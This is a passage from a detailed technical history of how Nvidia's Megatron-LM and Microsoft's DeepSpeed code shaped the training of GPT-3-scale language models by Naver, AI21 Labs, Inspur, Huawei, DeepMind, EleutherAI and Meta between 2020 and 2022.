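Nvidia's researchers also compared their method with stage 3 of ZeRO. When training GPT-3 on 384 GPUs, their method reached 153 teraFLOP/s per GPU and ZeRO reached 144. On 1,536 GPUs, Nvidia's method fell only to 141, while ZeRO fell to 44. Doubling the number of GPUs from 768 to 1,536 left ZeRO's estimated training time at 74 days. The batch size was fixed, so with more GPUs each one had fewer sequences to process but still had to receive all the weights.

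The comparison is somewhat unfair to ZeRO, because Narayanan and colleagues used it without tensor parallelism and acknowledged that using both might scale better. Microsoft, which like Nvidia was testing its own product, reported in 2021 that a later version, ZeRO-Infinity, was about as efficient as the three-way combination for a 500-billion-parameter model on 512 V100s.

### Estimating the training time

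Narayanan and colleagues gave a formula for the length of a training run:

time ≈ 8 × tokens × parameters / (GPUs × speed per GPU)

The usual formula for compute has a 6 instead of an 8. The additional two operations come from discarding activations to save memory, which means running the forward pass a second time. For GPT-3 on 1,024 A100s at 140 teraFLOP/s each, the formula gives

8 × (300 × 10⁹) × (175 × 10⁹) / (1,024 × 140 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.9 million seconds

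or 34 days. On a single V100, they estimated, the run would take 288 years.

The speed of 140 teraFLOP/s is 45 percent of the A100's peak, but it includes the repeated forward pass. Utilization is about 34 percent when counting only the operations that training requires. The difference matters when comparing laboratories, since only some of them include the repeated work.

The 34-day estimate also assumes that nothing goes wrong. Nvidia said in its summary of the research that its engineers ran each model for only a few hundred iterations to measure the speed. GPT-3's full run takes about 95,000 iterations at this batch size, or one every 31 seconds, so a few hundred would take a few hours. The test showed that the software was fast, but it was too short to show that training would stay stable, because a run that later diverges can look normal for much longer than that.

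### What a laboratory could download, and when

Nvidia had published the Megatron-LM code by early September 2019, with support for tensor and data parallelism. DeepSpeed followed on 10 February 2020. Microsoft's announcement, *ZeRO & DeepSpeed* (2020), describes all three stages of ZeRO, but the released code contained only stage 1. Microsoft had already used DeepSpeed to train Turing-NLG, its 17-billion-parameter model. ZeRO let the engineers split each layer across 4 GPUs instead of 16, which tripled the speed. Megatron-LM alone couldn't have run the model, because the model's 28 attention heads don't divide evenly among 16 GPUs.

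Stage 2 of ZeRO came out in May 2020, the month of the GPT-3 paper, with Microsoft's *ZeRO-2 & DeepSpeed*. DeepSpeed added pipeline parallelism in September, and Megatron-LM probably did a few months later. The US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory hosts a copy of Megatron-LM that lists versions 1.1 (September 2020), 2.0 (12 January 2021), 2.1 (5 February 2021) and 2.3 (11 April 2021). The note for version 2.1 concerns direct transfers between GPUs, which pipelining relies on, so Megatron-LM's pipeline parallelism was probably public by then. Stage 3 of ZeRO had arrived by April 2021, when InfoQ (2021) reported on a release that combined it with offloading, which moves some of the data out of GPU memory.

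| Date | New in the public code | Largest model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| By September 2019 | Megatron-LM: tensor and data parallelism | 8.3 billion parameters, trained |
| February 2020 | DeepSpeed: ZeRO stage 1 | 17 billion, trained |
| May 2020 | DeepSpeed: ZeRO stage 2 | 170 billion, speed test |
| September 2020 | DeepSpeed: pipeline parallelism | 1 trillion, speed test |
| By April 2021 | Megatron-LM: pipeline parallelism with interleaving; DeepSpeed: ZeRO stage 3 | 1 trillion, speed test |

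In mid-2020, a laboratory could download software that could run a model of GPT-3's size, but with almost no memory to spare on the GPUs of the day. By that autumn, it could download software that left much more memory free. At the 49 teraFLOP/s per GPU that Microsoft measured, training GPT-3 on 800 V100s would take three to four months, depending on whether that figure includes the repeated forward pass.

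The estimate fell to 34 days by April 2021 more because of hardware than software. Nvidia's speed per GPU was 2.9 times Microsoft's, but Nvidia used A100s, which have 2.5 times the peak speed of Microsoft's V100s, so the code was only modestly more efficient. The number of GPUs in the estimate also rose from 800 to 1,024. A laboratory that wanted to start in late 2020 would therefore have gained more from getting A100s than from waiting for better code.

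Nvidia also added a GPT-3 example to the repository. The instructions, in a version by Nvidia's Jared Casper, describe a script that configures Megatron-LM to train a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 1,024 GPUs, with each layer split 8 ways and the layers divided into 16 stages. One copy of the model occupies 128 GPUs, so the weights, gradients and optimizer data take about 22 GB on each. Nvidia's speed test used only 8 stages, which takes 44 GB per GPU and requires 80 GB cards. The script's layout would also work on older 40 GB A100s. Laboratories could now copy Nvidia's layout, whereas OpenAI had published none for GPT-3.

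### Megatron-Turing NLG

Microsoft and Nvidia combined their software to train Megatron-Turing NLG, their model with 530 billion parameters. Smith and colleagues took tensor parallelism from Megatron-LM, and pipeline and data parallelism from DeepSpeed. The layout follows the placement rule exactly. Each of 35 servers holds three of the 105 layers, and the eight GPUs in a server share each of its layers.

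They count 20 bytes per parameter instead of 16, because they also keep the gradients in FP32. That makes over 10 terabytes, or 38 GB on each of the 280 GPUs that hold one copy. They measured the speed with 8, 10 and 12 copies:

| Servers | GPUs | Seconds per iteration | TeraFLOP/s per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | 2,240 | 60.1 | 126 |
| 350 | 2,800 | 50.2 | 121 |
| 420 | 3,360 | 44.4 | 113 |

The increase in idle time predicted by the formula accounts for more than half of the decline. The batch has 1,920 sequences, so with single-sequence microbatches, each copy of the model receives 240 microbatches when there are 8 copies and 160 when there are 12. Idle time rises from 14 to 21 percent of working time, which alone would reduce the speed from 126 to about 119. At these speeds, training on the 270 billion tokens would take five to seven weeks without interruptions.

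The combined system was also slower than expected from Nvidia's earlier test. Narayanan and colleagues had reached 159 teraFLOP/s per GPU with a model of the same size on 2,240 GPUs of the same type. Smith and colleagues, counting operations the same way, reached 126, a fifth less. Their batch was smaller and their pipeline was not interleaved, which probably explains part of the difference. Laboratories that used Nvidia's best published speeds to estimate their training time could easily have underestimated it, even before allowing for failures.

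Smith and colleagues call stability a fundamental challenge at this scale but discuss it in a single paragraph. They found that the learning rate, the initialization and Adam's settings directly affected it, and they give the values they chose. They do not list the spikes they saw, describe any failed attempts in detail, or explain what they did when the loss rose. They report that the loss on held-out text was 3.15 after the first billion tokens, 2.31 after 12 billion and 1.85 at the end. Another team could use these numbers as a rough check on its own run, although its text and tokens would have to be very similar for the comparison to mean much.

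### Why Nvidia gave the code away

Nvidia's researchers said they wanted others to reproduce and extend their work, and to train large language models efficiently. The company also had a commercial interest, because it makes its money from hardware and Megatron-LM is written for that hardware. The code uses Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs and the special circuits in Nvidia's chips for 16-bit arithmetic, and the best results depend on the company's fast connections inside and between servers. A laboratory that adopted the software had a strong reason to buy or rent Nvidia's GPUs, and another reason to keep using them.

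Efficient training software may help Nvidia sell more GPUs, even though each model then needs fewer of them. At the speeds of early 2020, training a model of GPT-3's size was out of reach for most potential customers. Software that cut the time to about a month on 1,024 GPUs made it a project a company might pay for. That Nvidia published the code for this reason is an inference from its business, and its researchers may simply have followed common practice in their field.

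However, the later uses of the software fit the commercial explanation. Nvidia's *Megatron LM*, a later version of the code's instructions, reports speed tests on up to 3,072 A100s. In 2025, the company offered *NeMo GPT3 175B Pretrain 25.04 (DGXC Benchmarking)*, a package for measuring how fast a cluster of at least 128 GPUs trains GPT-3. Microsoft had a similar interest because it rents out GPUs through Azure. It has advertised Azure with a test of Nvidia's software on a 530-billion-parameter model, telling customers that the time per step fell almost in proportion as it added machines.

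### What the code did not include

Megatron-LM included the programs for feeding text to the model, but a laboratory still had to assemble hundreds of billions of tokens of training text itself. For Megatron-Turing NLG, Smith and colleagues combined 15 datasets, 11 of them from an open collection called the Pile, and processed two snapshots of Common Crawl themselves. About a quarter of the documents in the snapshots were in English and contained usable text, and a quality filter then removed about 80 percent of those. They also searched for near-duplicates and removed passages that appeared in the tests they planned to use.

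Smith and colleagues made OpenAI's published filtering rule more lenient, partly to reach the amount of text they wanted. Assuming they otherwise kept OpenAI's formula, a document with a quality score of 0.5 had about a 30 percent chance of being kept, instead of less than 3 percent. They checked samples by hand and judged the quality acceptable.

Running the cluster was also up to each laboratory. Nvidia published scripts for repeating the speed tests in its 2021 paper, but Jared Casper's instructions tell users to fill in all the settings specific to their cluster. The software doesn't choose the layout either. Narayanan and colleagues offered rules of thumb instead of an automatic search, and they warned that slower connections between servers would reduce performance. Each server in Selene had eight fast network cards for this traffic alone. A laboratory with a weaker network had to work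 out which layout suited it, and its engineers had to find and replace faulty machines during a run.

The code included some protection against instability. Besides gradient clipping, Shoeybi and colleagues used dynamic loss scaling with FP16. It multiplies the loss by a large factor so that small gradients do not round to zero, and reduces the factor when numbers become too large. Larger versions of BERT, a Google language model that fills in missing words, had performed worse instead of better until Shoeybi and colleagues moved layer normalization.

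Settings that worked for one model could fail for a larger one. The 8.3-billion-parameter Megatron model started from random weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, five times the value used for Megatron-Turing NLG. Smith and colleagues do not say how large a standard deviation made their training fail. A team that kept the older value for a much larger model would have been taking a serious risk, and a short speed test would not necessarily have revealed the problem. If the loss began to climb weeks later, the software could reload a checkpoint, but the engineers had to find the remedy themselves.

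## Which labs of 2021 used the open code and which built their own

Between December 2020 and December 2021, at least six organizations besides OpenAI trained or announced GPT-3-scale models without Nvidia or Microsoft as a partner. Some used Megatron-LM or DeepSpeed, and others used different software. If the open code saved a great deal of time, the labs that used it should have finished sooner or needed fewer resources than the others. Megatron-Turing NLG is not useful for this comparison because the companies that trained it had written the code themselves.

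The table gives the date of each model's announcement, except for Gopher, where it gives the end of training.

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters | Training tokens | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | 280 billion | 300 billion | Google's TPUs | JAX and Haiku |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | April 2021 | 207 billion | About 42 billion (estimate) | 2,048 Ascend 910 chips, later 1,024 | MindSpore |
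| HyperCLOVA, largest version | Naver | May 2021 | 204 billion | Uncertain | Probably the same as for the smaller version | Probably Megatron-LM |
| HyperCLOVA, smaller version | Naver | September 2021 | 82 billion | 300 billion | 1,024 A100 GPUs | Megatron-LM |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 billion | 300 billion | Nvidia GPUs | Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | September 2021 | 246 billion | 180 billion | 2,128 GPUs | Not named |
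| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | December 2021 | 260 billion | Uncertain | Partly supplied by Peng Cheng Laboratory | Probably PaddlePaddle |

PanGu-α and Yuan 1.0 trained on far fewer tokens than GPT-3, so their parameter counts alone make them look closer to it than they were.

### Naver and AI21 Labs

Naver, a South Korean internet company, used both the published recipe and the open code. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that Naver based HyperCLOVA on Megatron-LM and gave it GPT-3's architecture. The six smallest models have the same learning rates as OpenAI's models of similar size. For the two largest, with 39 and 82 billion parameters, Naver chose dimensions between those of OpenAI's 13-billion-parameter model and GPT-3.

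Naver trained its 82-billion-parameter model on 128 Nvidia servers with 1,024 A100s, taking 13.4 days to process 150 billion tokens. By Nvidia's formula for training time, which includes the repeated forward pass, each GPU ran at about 83 teraFLOP/s, or 27 percent of its peak. In Nvidia's own tests, a 76-billion-parameter model reached 140 teraFLOP/s per GPU on the same number of A100s. At that speed, Naver's run would have taken just under 8 days.

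Several things could explain the gap. The 13.4 days may include interruptions, which a short speed test avoids. Naver may have used a version of Megatron-LM without interleaving, or it may have skipped the repeated forward pass, in which case the GPUs did less work than the formula assumes. Its batch of 1,024 sequences was also about a third smaller than GPT-3's, which leaves fewer microbatches to keep a pipeline busy. Even with Nvidia's code and recommended hardware, Naver took about 1.7 times as long as Nvidia's published speeds implied. But writing comparable software would have taken Naver much longer than the extra five or six days.

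Kim and colleagues cover only models of up to 82 billion parameters. Naver had announced a 204-billion-parameter version in May 2021, and very probably trained it with the same code on the same machine. The timing suggests that the code saved Naver time as well as salaries. The company said it had installed its supercomputer in October 2020, a month after DeepSpeed added pipeline parallelism and a few months before Megatron-LM probably did. If Naver had needed another six months to write its own software, much of an expensive machine would have sat idle or been used for smaller models.

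AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, is the clearest case of a small company using the open code to reach GPT-3's size. It announced Jurassic-1 in August 2021, 15 months after the GPT-3 paper. By then it had reportedly raised about $34.5 million, and it had no chips of its own and no parent company with a large software division. Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed gave it a working system for splitting a model across GPUs, although it still had to find the money and engineers to run it. AI21 might have managed without the open code, but it would have had to spend part of a small budget on software that larger rivals already had.

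### Inspur and Yuan 1.0

Inspur, a Chinese server manufacturer, described its methods in detail but did not name the training software it used. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) combine tensor, pipeline and data parallelism in *Yuan 1.0* and cite Nvidia's two Megatron-LM papers. Inspur's white paper on the model, *“源1.0”大模型技术白皮书* (2022), also credits Megatron-LM with the method for splitting each layer.

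The layout follows Nvidia's placement rule. Eight GPUs in a server share each layer, every server holds two of the 76 layers, and 38 servers hold one copy of the model. Seven copies occupy 2,128 GPUs. Each copy processes 480 microbatches per batch. By Nvidia's formula, which Wu and colleagues also give, the idle time is therefore 37/480 of the working time, or about 8 percent.

Wu and colleagues also used this kind of analysis to choose the model's shape. Adding layers lengthens the pipeline and increases the idle time, while widening them increases the arithmetic faster than the amount of data that GPUs have to exchange. They therefore gave Yuan 1.0 fewer layers than GPT-3 (76 instead of 96) and made them a third wider. According to their formula for tensor parallelism, this means about a third more arithmetic for every number exchanged. The choice was fairly safe, since OpenAI's scaling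 laws paper had found that a model's shape has little effect on its loss.

The team reports a steady 45 percent of the GPUs' theoretical peak, close to the 47 percent that Nvidia measured with a 146-billion-parameter model on 1,536 A100s. It does not name the type of GPU. If they were A100s and the figure includes the repeated forward pass, the whole run would have taken about two weeks. Naver's 27 percent is not directly comparable because it is based on the total length of a run, not the speed during normal operation.

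Yuan 1.0 used about 3,070 petaflop/s-days of compute, 16 percent less than GPT-3's 3,640, if we count six operations per parameter and token as OpenAI did. Wu and colleagues report 4,095 for Yuan 1.0 because they count eight.

Inspur may have run Megatron-LM, modified it, or written its own program from Nvidia's papers. A competent team could have reached 45 percent in any of these ways, so the figure doesn't show which one Inspur used. Yuan 1.0 is therefore good evidence that Nvidia's published methods helped Inspur, but not that Nvidia's code did.

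### Huawei's MindSpore

The Chinese electronics company Huawei built PanGu-α with Peng Cheng Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, and other partners. They trained it on Huawei's Ascend 910 chips using MindSpore, Huawei's machine-learning library (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, *PanGu-α*, 2021). To use Megatron-LM, they would have had to adapt it to both.

Megatron-LM's programmers wrote a special version of the model with the splitting built in. In MindSpore, a developer instead writes the model as if for a single chip and adds a short note to each operation saying how to divide its inputs. The software then works out where the chips must exchange data and adds those steps. The developer still has to choose the divisions. Zeng and colleagues planned to add an automatic search for the best combination but had not yet built it.

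Huawei wrote its own code, but the methods it used were already published. The notes in Zeng and colleagues' sample code show it dividing the feed-forward and attention blocks by columns and then by rows, as Megatron-LM does. They cite the original Megatron-LM paper among several sources for this type of parallelism, including Google's Mesh-TensorFlow, an earlier system for dividing matrices across chips, and they cite Microsoft's ZeRO paper for dividing the optimizer data.

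PanGu-α's layout is also very similar to the one in Nvidia's example script for GPT-3. It used the same 8-way split of each layer and the same 16 stages, so each copy of the model occupied 128 chips. Huawei kept each layer within one server, put successive stages on different servers in the same rack, and put different copies in different racks. Like Nvidia's rule, this placement is based on the speed of the connections.

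Unlike Nvidia's script, Huawei's system divided the optimizer data among the 16 copies, as stage 1 of ZeRO does. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, the weights, gradients and optimizer data would take about 26 GB on each chip without this step and about 8 GB with it. According to Zeng and colleagues, the processors available at the time had 30 to 40 GB of memory, so the saving left much more room for activations.

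The PanGu-α paper came out in the same month as Nvidia's study of how to combine the methods and does not cite it. Huawei's engineers must have settled on their layout before they could have read that study. They may have drawn on earlier work, since Microsoft had announced a three-way combination in September 2020. But it seems a team with a large cluster and a good understanding of its network could arrive at Nvidia's rule without Nvidia's help.

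Huawei also used part of OpenAI's recipe. The two smaller PanGu-α models used β₂ values of 0.999 and 0.98 in Adam and a weight decay of 0.01. For the largest, Zeng and colleagues switched to GPT-3's values of 0.95 and 0.1, but their learning rate was a third of GPT-3's. Yuan 1.0 used the same β₂ and weight decay as GPT-3, but its learning rate was more than two and a half times GPT-3's.

### DeepMind and Baidu

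DeepMind trained Gopher on TPUs, the chips its owner Google designs for machine learning. It used JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, and Haiku, DeepMind's own library for building neural networks with JAX. Both are general tools that provide much less of what a lab needs to train a large language model than Megatron-LM does. DeepMind's engineers therefore had to write more of the system themselves, but they could work with Google, which made both the chips and JAX.

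DeepMind could also read the papers on tensor parallelism and ZeRO, which both appeared in 2019, well before it trained Gopher. The open code was less useful in the autumn of 2020, when pipeline parallelism had only just been added to it. Even a laboratory with Nvidia GPUs would have been among the first to use the combined software for a full training run of Gopher's size.

Baidu, the Chinese internet company, announced ERNIE 3.0 Titan in December 2021. It develops its own machine-learning library, PaddlePaddle, and presumably used it for the model. Peng Cheng Laboratory, which had worked on PanGu-α, provided computing support. All the other models had been announced earlier except Gopher, which DeepMind made public the same month. Having its own library did not guarantee Baidu an early result, although it may have started later than the other labs.

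Labs that built their own training code also used or released open-source software. JAX, Haiku and PaddlePaddle are open source, and Huawei published the part of MindSpore that splits models across chips so that others could train large language models. The labs differed mainly in the code they started from. Naver and AI21 could use code already written for GPT-like models on Nvidia hardware, while DeepMind and Huawei adapted general libraries that suited their own chips.

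### Whether the open code made followers faster

The dates do not show that labs using Megatron-LM were faster. DeepMind finished training Gopher 7 months after the GPT-3 paper, and Huawei and its partners presented PanGu-α after 11 months. Naver announced its largest model after 12 months and AI21 after 15, while Baidu took 19. Inspur announced Yuan 1.0 after 16 months, but the company can't be assigned to either group.

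The Gopher date is when training ended, a year before DeepMind published the model, while the Naver and AI21 dates are when they announced their models. Naver and AI21 may have finished training some time earlier, so the true gap between them and DeepMind could be smaller than it looks. AI21 probably completed Jurassic-1 around the middle of 2021.

PanGu-α may not have been finished when Huawei presented it. Zeng and colleagues list a schedule of 260,000 weight updates, or about 409 billion tokens at the batch sizes they give. Wu and colleagues report only 796 petaflop/s-days of compute for the model, which by their formula corresponds to about 42 billion tokens. Zeng and colleagues describe their models as under-trained, and they ran their main language tests only on the two smaller ones. Five months later, Kim and colleagues still referred to the largest model as ongoing work. If the smaller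 token count is right, PanGu-α shows that Huawei could run a model of this size efficiently by April 2021, but not that it had matched GPT-3's training.

That leaves Gopher as the only solid example of a laboratory moving quickly without the open code. It is a strong example, because Gopher was larger than GPT-3, trained on the same number of tokens and outperformed it on most tests. It shows that Megatron-LM was not necessary, at least for a laboratory with DeepMind's resources. But DeepMind had begun enlarging its language models before the GPT-3 paper appeared, so seven months understates the time it needed to build everything from nothing.

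Unlike most laboratories, DeepMind and Huawei also had access to chips designed within their own corporate groups, the engineers who wrote the software for them, and enough machines for a long run. Huawei's team started with 2,048 chips and could give up half of them partway through for other experiments. Laboratories with this much support were likely to be early whatever Nvidia published, and they were the least likely to use Megatron-LM because it did not run on their chips. Comparing dates alone therefore makes the open code look less useful than it was.

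Labs with very different budgets used Megatron-LM, so money alone does not explain the choice. Naver could afford a supercomputer and probably could have paid for its own software, but it bought Nvidia's hardware and used the code that came with it. AI21 had much less money and made the same choice. Without a chip designer's software team behind them, both would probably have taken longer than DeepMind or Huawei to build an equivalent.

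## EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B

EleutherAI was a group of volunteers with no funding and no chips of its own. In July 2020 it set out to replicate GPT-3 and make the result public. It worked from OpenAI's paper and later also used Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed. In February 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3.

EleutherAI's early members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from fields other than machine learning, according to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022). They worked on Discord, an online chat platform, where anyone could read the discussions and join in. Nobody received a salary, and some members lost interest or delivered their work late.

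### From donated TPUs to borrowed GPUs

The group started with Google's TPUs, because Connor Leahy, one of its founders, already had free access to many of them through a Google program for researchers. Megatron-LM did not run on TPUs, so the members wrote their first training code, GPT-Neo, with Google's Mesh-TensorFlow. They struggled for a long time with poorly documented software, according to EleutherAI's history of its first year. They used GPT-Neo to train models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, which they regarded as practice and did not release until March 2021.

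In December 2020 EleutherAI started a new repository, GPT-NeoX, for Nvidia GPUs. On 2 January 2021 it announced a deal with CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs over the internet. Under the deal, which involved no payment, CoreWeave would lend EleutherAI enough GPUs to train a GPT-3-scale model. In return, EleutherAI would thank the company publicly, try to produce a smaller version that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights.

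The code was ready before the hardware. EleutherAI described the code as mostly stable in March 2021, and by July said it could handle 175 billion parameters or more. But a worldwide GPU shortage delayed CoreWeave's cluster until the autumn. While they waited, members used their TPUs to train GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that performed about as well as OpenAI's model of similar size. One estimate is that having GPT-3's own code would have saved the group two months, but the members would probably still have had to wait for the GPUs.

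When the cluster was nearly finished, its speed was disappointing. According to EleutherAI's account of its second year, the engineers needed two weeks of trial and error to get good results from InfiniBand, a type of fast network that was new to them. They had also forgotten to plan storage for the checkpoints, which they wanted to keep for research. At 12 bytes per parameter, each checkpoint would take about 240 GB. Their settings called for one every 500 weight updates, which would produce 300 checkpoints totaling 72 TB. Members had to move old checkpoints by hand, and the run crashed more than once because they forgot.

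Training ended in late January 2022. EleutherAI (2022) announced the model on 2 February and let anyone download the weights a week later. It delayed the release to thank the companies that had donated computing time. CoreWeave was already offering the model through a new online service, so it gained more than publicity from the deal.

### What the group copied

Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) explain in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that choosing hyperparameters with a sweep, which means training a model many times with different settings, was impractical at 20 billion parameters, so they used GPT-3's settings as a guide. Linear interpolation between OpenAI's peak learning rates for 13 and 175 billion parameters gives 0.98 × 10⁻⁴ at 20 billion, and the group used 0.97 × 10⁻⁴.

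The text of their paper misprints this value as 0.97 × 10⁻⁵, ten times too low, but the list of settings in the appendix is correct. The group also published that list as a file with its code, so a team that used the file would avoid copying the error from the text.

EleutherAI also used GPT-3's Adam settings and its batch size of about 3.15 million tokens. OpenAI had used a smaller batch for its 13-billion-parameter model, but the larger one let EleutherAI process text faster. For the initialization, which the GPT-3 paper does not describe, the group mostly used Nguyen and Salazar's 2019 rule, which gives a standard deviation of √(2/(5 × width)), or 0.008 for this model. Microsoft and Nvidia's rule for Megatron-Turing NLG would have given almost the same value, 0.007.

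EleutherAI built its training code on Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed. The code used Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism to split each layer across two GPUs and pipeline parallelism to divide the layers into four stages, so one copy of the model filled one eight-GPU server. Training used 12 of these servers, each holding its own copy. Nvidia's rule of thumb was to split each layer across all eight GPUs, but EleutherAI found its own layout faster on its hardware.

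This layout depended on DeepSpeed's ZeRO. At 16 bytes per parameter, the weights, gradients and optimizer data take 320 GB, or 40 GB on each of eight GPUs. The group's A100s had 40 GB each, so this would have left no room for activations. Stage 1 of ZeRO divided the optimizer data among the 12 copies of the model and reduced the requirement to about 12.5 GB per GPU.

Each GPU ran at 117 teraFLOP/s, or 38 percent of its peak. Nvidia, which developed the software, had reached 135 teraFLOP/s in a test with an 18-billion-parameter model, so the volunteers' speed was about 13 percent lower. At 117 teraFLOP/s, Nvidia's formula gives 78 days for the whole run, and Black and colleagues report 76. The speed per GPU was well above Naver's average with Megatron-LM, although Naver was training a larger model on ten times as many GPUs.

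Sid Black, who did most of the work on the model, later said that Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed were frustrating and time-consuming to use and extend. But he found Megatron-LM very fast and was glad to have both tools.

### What it changed

| | GPT-3 | GPT-NeoX-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Token positions | Learned table | Rotary embeddings |
| Attention and feed-forward blocks | One after the other | Side by side |
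| Attention | Alternates between full and sparse layers | Full in every layer |
| Vocabulary | From GPT-2 | Same size, rebuilt for the new dataset |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Warmup | 375 million tokens | About 4.7 billion tokens |

Rotary embeddings encode a token's position by rotating some of the numbers that represent it, so that attention depends on the distance between two tokens. The group had used them successfully in earlier models. EleutherAI left out GPT-3's sparse layers, which compare each token with only some of the others, to keep the code simpler. The new vocabulary has single tokens for runs of spaces, which are common in computer code. In an early draft, Black and colleagues report that this vocabulary needs about 10 percent fewer tokens than GPT-2's to represent text from the group's dataset.

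Running the attention and feed-forward blocks in parallel reduces communication between GPUs, because the GPUs that share a layer can add up both blocks' results in one step instead of two. The same change had made training 15 percent faster in the code for GPT-J.

The change also led to a mistake. The group intended the two blocks to share one layer normalization, but an oversight in the code gave each its own. The group noticed only when the run was too far along to restart. Later tests with small models showed no difference in performance.

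With so many changes, OpenAI's settings no longer clearly applied. Black and colleagues write that their hyperparameters were almost certainly "no longer optimal, and potentially never were". The published recipe gave them a safe starting point, but they couldn't afford to test how much better other settings would have been.

The EleutherAI team also had experience that the GPT-3 paper and the open code could not provide. Stella Biderman, the project's lead scientist, said they largely knew what they were doing because they had already trained several models with up to 6 billion parameters. They had also talked at length with researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, much as Collins's laser builders learned from people who had built a laser. Biderman added that they were short of compute, so they tested less than they should have, made their best guess, and probably got a bit lucky.

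### The Pile

OpenAI had not released GPT-3's dataset, and CoreWeave says no public dataset of suitable size and quality existed at the time. EleutherAI's members therefore spent months building one, the Pile, in their spare time, and published a paper on it on 1 January 2021. The Pile contains 825 GiB of text from 22 sources. Like GPT-3's data, it includes web pages, books and Wikipedia, but it also has scientific papers, court opinions, patents, computer code, film subtitles and chat logs. Like OpenAI, the group repeated the sources it considered better.

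Companies soon used the Pile to train much larger models. AI21 Labs told Black and colleagues that it had trained Jurassic-1 on the Pile, so the company got its training text as well as much of its software for free. Microsoft and Nvidia drew on the Pile for Megatron-Turing NLG, and Meta used part of it for OPT-175B. The volunteers did not train a model as large as GPT-3, but they supplied training text, which OpenAI had withheld, to companies that did.

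EleutherAI had planned to stop after one pass through the Pile, which was about 300 billion tokens, the same amount OpenAI had used for GPT-3. But the loss was still falling, so it began a second pass. Training ran for 150,000 updates of 3.15 million tokens each, or about 472 billion tokens, although EleutherAI itself reported 400 billion. That is 20 to 24 tokens per parameter, which happens to be close to the ratio DeepMind recommended two months after training ended.

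### Why it stopped at 20 billion

GPT-NeoX-20B took about 5.7 × 10²² operations to train, or 18 percent of GPT-3's compute. Another estimate puts the figure at 9.3 × 10²², or 30 percent. The model came close to GPT-3 on some tests but not on others. Without being shown examples, it correctly predicted the last word of 72 percent of the passages in the LAMBADA test, compared with 75 percent for GPT-3. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 26 percent and GPT-3 scored 41 percent.

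One explanation for why EleutherAI stopped so far short of GPT-3's size is that the replication failed because the group did not have enough compute or expertise. A community member who goes by cfoster0 says the group had the means but stopped for other reasons, including reluctance to speed up a race to build more powerful AI.

The group's writing from 2021 mostly supports the first explanation, at least on compute. In March it was waiting for hardware to scale up, and in July it was still working with CoreWeave to find GPUs. The cluster it eventually used had 96 A100s. At the same speed per GPU, training GPT-3 on them would have taken about 14 months. With a single copy of GPT-3 spread across all 96 GPUs, the weights, gradients and optimizer data would have taken up 29 of the 40 GB on each. CoreWeave had originally promised enough GPUs for a GPT-3-scale model, so cfoster0 may be right that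 the group could have obtained more by waiting.

The case that EleutherAI lacked expertise is weaker. The group trained its model at a good speed and finished the run. But a model of 20 billion parameters is easier to train than one of 175 billion. EleutherAI used FP16, the number format that the BigScience team suspected when its 104-billion-parameter model diverged, and it might have had the same problem at that size.

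Many EleutherAI members worried about the dangers of advanced AI, including a race to develop it. Black and colleagues defended releasing GPT-NeoX-20B partly by arguing that the most aggressive laboratories already had stronger models and would gain little from it. They warned that this argument depended on the circumstances. It would have been harder to make for an open model as capable as GPT-3.

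Still, EleutherAI was publicly working toward GPT-3's size until the hardware failed to arrive, so caution was probably not the original reason for stopping short. Caution may help explain why the group did not train a larger model afterwards. More ordinary reasons were that several leaders left for other jobs in 2022 and that, by the end of that year, other organizations had released open models as large as GPT-3.

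The value of free code depends on which explanation is right. If EleutherAI lacked GPUs, better code would not have got them to 175 billion parameters. If they lacked expertise, the code could not replace engineers who had trained larger models. If cfoster0 is right, the volunteers could have built GPT-3 with a published recipe, free software and borrowed GPUs, but chose not to. In that case, publishing training code does far more to spread the ability to build such models than the other two explanations suggest.

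Black and colleagues thought the code mattered less than the knowledge that enlarging language models works. They pointed out that many organizations had written their own implementations. DeepMind and Huawei had done so, but both had large software teams. EleutherAI had no such team and built its code on Nvidia's and Microsoft's.

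## Meta's OPT-175B

Meta's OPT-175B is a dense model with 175 billion parameters, the same number as the largest GPT-3 model. Meta trained it between November 2021 and January 2022 and released it in May 2022, two years after the GPT-3 paper. Zhang and colleagues set out to match GPT-3's size and performance, so OPT-175B is a stricter replication than the models from Naver, AI21 Labs or EleutherAI. It is also the best documented of these models. Besides the paper, Meta published its training code, metaseq, and a 114-page logbook that its engineers kept as they worked. Researchers could apply for the weights under a noncommercial license.

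The OPT-175B team had five engineers, about 1,000 GPUs and three months, according to Teague's *Has It Trained Yet?* (2022), a set of unofficial notes on a talk by Meta's Susan Zhang. The engineers calculated that training would take about 33 days without interruptions, which left them about two months to design the model and choose its settings.

### What Meta reused

OPT-175B has the same number of layers and attention heads as GPT-3, the same width and most of the same hyperparameters. Its initialization, which Meta copied from Nvidia's Megatron-LM code, corrects for the model's depth. Each attention or feed-forward block adds its output to a running total, which can grow too large in a model with many layers. The code therefore divides the standard deviation of the initial weights in each block's output matrix by √(2 × layers). For 96 layers the divisor is about 14, which reduces the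 standard deviation from 0.006 to about 0.0004.

The training text came partly from the Pile, EleutherAI's public collection. Meta added Reddit discussions and text it had gathered for an earlier model. The combined text came to about 180 billion tokens, so training on the scheduled 300 billion meant going through it about 1.7 times. Zhang and colleagues found that the Pile contained many duplicate documents and advised future users to remove them.

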